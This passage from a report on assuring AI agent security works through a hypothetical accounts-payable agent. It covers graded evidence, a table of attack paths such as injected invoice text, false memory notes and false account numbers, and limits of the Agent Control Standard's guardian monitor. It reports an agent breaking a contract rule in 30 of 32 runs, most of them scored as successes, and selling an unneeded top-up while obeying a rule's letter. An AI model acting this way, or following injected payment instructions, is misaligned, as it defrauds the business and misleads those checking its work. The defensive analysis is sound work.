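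The case also needs a precise description of the system, a target for acceptable risk and an assessment of the remaining risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that without the description, it is unclear what the case is about.

Feakins and colleagues warn that an assurance case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the organisation already wanted to do. They also note that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and that moving from one to the other has practical difficulties. One obvious difference is that security involves attackers, who can study the case and look for gaps in it.

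### Grading the evidence

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Xiaowei Huang (2026) proposes three grades for requirements. A requirement is established if the evidence meets a standard chosen for it. It is addressed but not established if some method can examine it and the evidence falls short. It is unaddressed if no method in use can examine it.

Huang applied this to 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 of them as failures. Adding three other methods brought the number of runs with at least one flag to 407. Huang does not treat the other 49 as evidence of compliance, because a failure that none of the methods is designed to detect would not be flagged.

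One rule prohibited the agent from restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. When Huang replayed the calls through a gate that enforces the rule, the gate rejected all 30. Huang counts the rule as established only for the system with the gate, and claims nothing else about that system because nobody had run the agent with the gate in place. Likewise, the accounts-payable company can't assume its old test results still hold after it adds a layer.

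An agent can also obey a rule but miss its purpose. In one run, the agent checked a customer's data usage before selling more data, as the rules required. It found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, said there was plenty left, and sold a $2 top-up anyway. Even if the accounts-payable agent looks up a purchase order before every payment, the company doesn't know whether it acts on what it finds.

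### The verdict on the accounts-payable agent

The example below gives Huang's grades the plainer names covered, partly covered and open. The test results are invented. Suppose the company made two cheap changes and then repeated its tests. The permission broker now requires approval once payments to one supplier pass $10,000 in a week, and the model's host cuts the agent off when its daily bill reaches a fixed limit.

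> This verdict covers the accounts-payable agent as it ran on 1 December 2026, with the versions and settings in the attached list. The evidence supports the claim that the stack prevents the first three kinds of harm in the table and reduces the next six. It does not support the vendor's claim of complete protection.

| Path | Verdict | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk theft of supplier records (path A) | Covered | The broker releases one record per invoice; none of 300 attacks got a second | A database call might bypass the broker |
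| Single payment above $10,000 without approval | Covered | The broker refused all 50 attempts | An employee might approve without looking |
| Huge computing bill (T17) | Covered | The daily limit held in all 10 trials | An attacker can use the limit to stop the agent for a day |
| False account number in an email or invoice (path B, T1, T11) | Partly covered | 3 of 20 attacks led to a payment | The filter and the judge read the same text |
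| False note in memory (T4) | Partly covered | 2 of 10 attacks worked | Ten attacks are too few to give a reliable rate |
| Claim split across invoices (T15) | Partly covered | The broker stopped 7 of 10 | The other three sent one invoice a week |
| Prices or payment limits revealed by email (T7, T18) | Partly covered | 4 of 20 attacks worked | The judge can't tell which facts are secret |
| Payment the agent should have refused or held (T12, T14) | Partly covered | 4 of 20 went through | The broker sees a permitted payment |
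| Genuine invoice blocked by planted wording (T10) | Partly covered | 4 of 10 blocked; staff released them the same day | Staff may be away |
| False account number from a trusted database or PDF reader (path C, T3, T19, T20) | Open | All 20 attacks worked | No layer checks the number |

> The company has not assessed T2, T5, T6, T8, T9, T13, T16 or T21, and this verdict does not cover them. The company also wrote most of the attacks itself, and a real attacker may think of better ones. Two expert testers got a false invoice paid on their second day. The agent completed 78 of 100 ordinary tasks, and staff will do the rest by hand. The agent may read invoices and prepare payments now. It may not make payments or give account numbers to staff until the bank refuses payments to any account that an employee has not confirmed by phone. After that, the largest loss the company has identified is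 about $40,000, from a dishonest supplier billing $10,000 a week to its own account during the four weeks between reviews of supplier totals. The finance director accepts this risk until 1 June 2027.

The company shouldn't turn the table into a score. A criminal needs only one uncovered path, so a score like "nine of ten paths at least partly covered" would be falsely reassuring.

The 300 attacks in the first row are weaker evidence if many of them are nearly identical. Huang's 456 runs, for example, were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. If all the runs were treated as independent, the highest plausible violation rate for a rule the agent never broke would be 0.66%. Huang counted the 114 tasks instead and got 2.6%.

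### Remedies for the open path

The company has five possible remedies for path C, the fraud that begins with a changed account number on the supplier portal. Their costs are rough guesses for a company that handles 2,000 invoices a month.

| Remedy | What would change | Cost | What could still go wrong on path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different kind of layer | The bank refuses accounts that nobody has confirmed by phone | A call and a short delay for each new or changed account | The employee skips the call, or the phone number on file is false too |
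| Remove a permission | Suppliers can no longer edit account numbers on the portal | Staff enter every change by hand | An employee enters a false number |
| Separate reading from acting | One agent reads emails and fills in a fixed form, and another pays from the form | Two agents to build and test, and unusual requests go to staff | The false number still comes from the database |
| Require human approval | An employee approves every payment | About 67 hours a month, at two minutes an invoice | The number matches the database, so the employee approves it |
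| Do not deploy | Staff do all the work | The savings the company expected | Staff look up the same false number |

Only the first two do much about path C. Human approval helps only if the person has information that the agent lacks, which a phone call to the supplier provides. Abandoning the agent would still leave the false number in the database.

The order would be different for another path. Separating reading from acting works well against hidden text in an invoice, because the agent that pays never sees the text. It is weaker against path B, because a false account number still fits the form. If the company could neither get its bank to enforce the phone check nor close the portal, it should keep the agent away from payments.

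Adding a layer is the wrong fix when it would examine the same information as the existing ones, as a second text filter would. It is also the wrong fix when the agent has a permission it doesn't need, because removing the permission stops every attack that depends on it. And as Huang notes, a layer that can only block actions can't enforce a rule that requires one, such as "perform a diagnostic after every repair".

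Huang's test for whether to add a checking method also works fairly well for security layers. The new method should examine something the others can't, apply to conditions they don't cover, give stronger evidence, or uncover requirements that nobody had written down. A vendor that sells layers will seldom suggest removing one of the agent's permissions instead, so the buyer has to raise that option.

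### What to ask for in the contract

The verdict depends on facts that only the vendor knows, and the contract is the best place to secure them. A buyer can ask for:

- **The test data and settings.** The vendor supplies the cases behind each advertised rate, the product version, the thresholds and how it counted referrals to a human. If it won't release the attacks, it could let the buyer inspect them.
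- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model inside a layer, the company that hosts it or a default setting. Detection rules may need to change overnight, so a dated log is enough for those.
- **The right to test.** The buyer may attack its own installation, hire others to do it and share the results with its insurer. Without written permission, the vendor might mistake the test for a real attack and suspend the account.
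- **Stated exclusions.** The vendor lists the channels, file types and threats that the product doesn't handle.
- **A way out.** The buyer may cancel if the product does much worse in a repeat of the vendor's own test than the vendor said it would.

A small customer may not get all of this, but a refusal is still useful because the company can record the missing fact as an objection in its verdict.

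US regulators have imposed similar terms on companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Evolv over its claims about AI-powered weapons scanners. The proposed settlement would ban unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The FTC has also finalized an order against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, according to the law firm Hudson Cook, and must now keep the data, test protocols and statistical analyses behind its claims.

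Neither case involved a product for protecting AI agents, so they don't settle how the FTC would treat a claim to stop every attack on an agent. But the FTC wouldn't ignore such a claim just because the customers are businesses. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, counted eight recent FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims, seven of which involved marketing to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026) reports in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* that scrutiny of such claims had intensified by August 2026.

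### What insurers cover

The company could also try to insure against the loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (May 2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In their public materials, insurers took a position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
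| Silent: the policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The first row is an upper limit because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and did not examine actual policies. They expect a study of the contracts would find much less cover. One exclusion, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, applies to 39 of the 55 threats.

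For path C, the company should check its crime policy, which insures against fraud. Leung and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under such policies. The company should ask its insurer in writing, "If our agent gives an employee a criminal's account number and the employee pays it, are we covered?"

No insurance product in the study expressly covers or excludes Willison's lethal trifecta. Leung and colleagues argue that a company should first remove one of the trifecta's three parts, such as the agent's access to private data, and that buying insurance doesn't replace this step.

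An insurer's willingness to cover a threat is also weak evidence that the threat is under control. None of the AI insurance products in the study has detailed public loss records. A companion study by the same team, covering 3,054 public incidents, found little relation between the threats insurers cover and the incidents that occur. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

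### What the Agent Control Standard requires

Vendors may soon cite a standard as well. On 2 September 2026, OWASP announced the Agent Control Standard (ACS), which it describes as a way to enforce safety policies across different agent platforms (*Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, OWASP, 2026). The standard began inside Zenity and first appeared in May, according to *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026). Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means.

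ACS connects an agent to a separate program, called a guardian, that rules on the agent's actions. A draft of version 0.1.0, *Agent Control Standard*, has a required core and several optional parts. The core requires the agent's software to report at least the start and end of each session, the incoming message or trigger, every proposed tool call and its result, and the agent's reply. The guardian can respond with allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The system must also keep a record of the session in which each entry depends on the earlier ones, and reject copies of old requests.

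Reporting what the agent saves to memory is recommended but not required, so a system could conform without giving the guardian a chance to stop the false note in T4. The inventory of the agent's components and the record of where each piece of data came from are also optional parts, not core requirements.

Conformity with the draft would support the useful claim that tool calls pass through a point where a layer can stop them. It wouldn't support a claim about coverage, because the core requirements set no miss rate and don't specify which actions the guardian must refuse. A guardian that allowed every new request would apparently conform. On path C, even a guardian that checked every request thoroughly would find only a permitted lookup of a permitted record.

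Montenegro, an industry analyst, finds a deeper limit in how people authorise agents. A person approves a goal, such as "pay this week's invoices", and the agent chooses the actions. Nobody recorded whether the person would have approved each action, so the guardian has nothing to check it against. This applies less to an agent with a narrow, predictable job. Montenegro advises companies to keep shrinking the part of their agents' activity that nobody controls rather than aim for complete coverage.

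### What reopens the verdict

Huang's framework ties evidence to one system, made up of the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings. A change to any of these may change what the agent does, so the company should list in advance the events that reopen its verdict.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New tool | Redraw the data flows, look for harmful combinations with existing tools, and rerun the fixed test cases |
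| New model or version, in the agent or a layer | Rerun the legitimate tasks and the attacks on the full stack |
| New permission or higher payment limit | Recalculate the largest loss and ask the finance director to accept it again |
| New vendor, or a vendor that changes its own model supplier | Check which layers now share a model, and test what they miss together |
| New edition of a threat catalogue | Compare the new entries with the threat table, and test any that apply |
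| Successful attack or near miss | Add it to the fixed cases and search the logs for earlier examples |

A new catalogue edition may take only an afternoon to deal with. A higher payment limit can matter much more, even though the software stays the same. If the weekly limit rose from $10,000 to $50,000, the possible loss to a dishonest supplier would rise from $40,000 to $200,000, and the finance director has not accepted a loss of that size.

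Some changes are unannounced, as when an older model answered instead of the one Yang had requested. The company should log the model's version with every call and set an alert for any difference. One optional part of the draft ACS would help, because it requires the agent's software to report every component added, removed or updated during a session.

The verdict also needs an end date, in case nobody notices a change. If the finance director hasn't renewed it by 1 June 2027, the broker should withdraw the agent's permission to pay.
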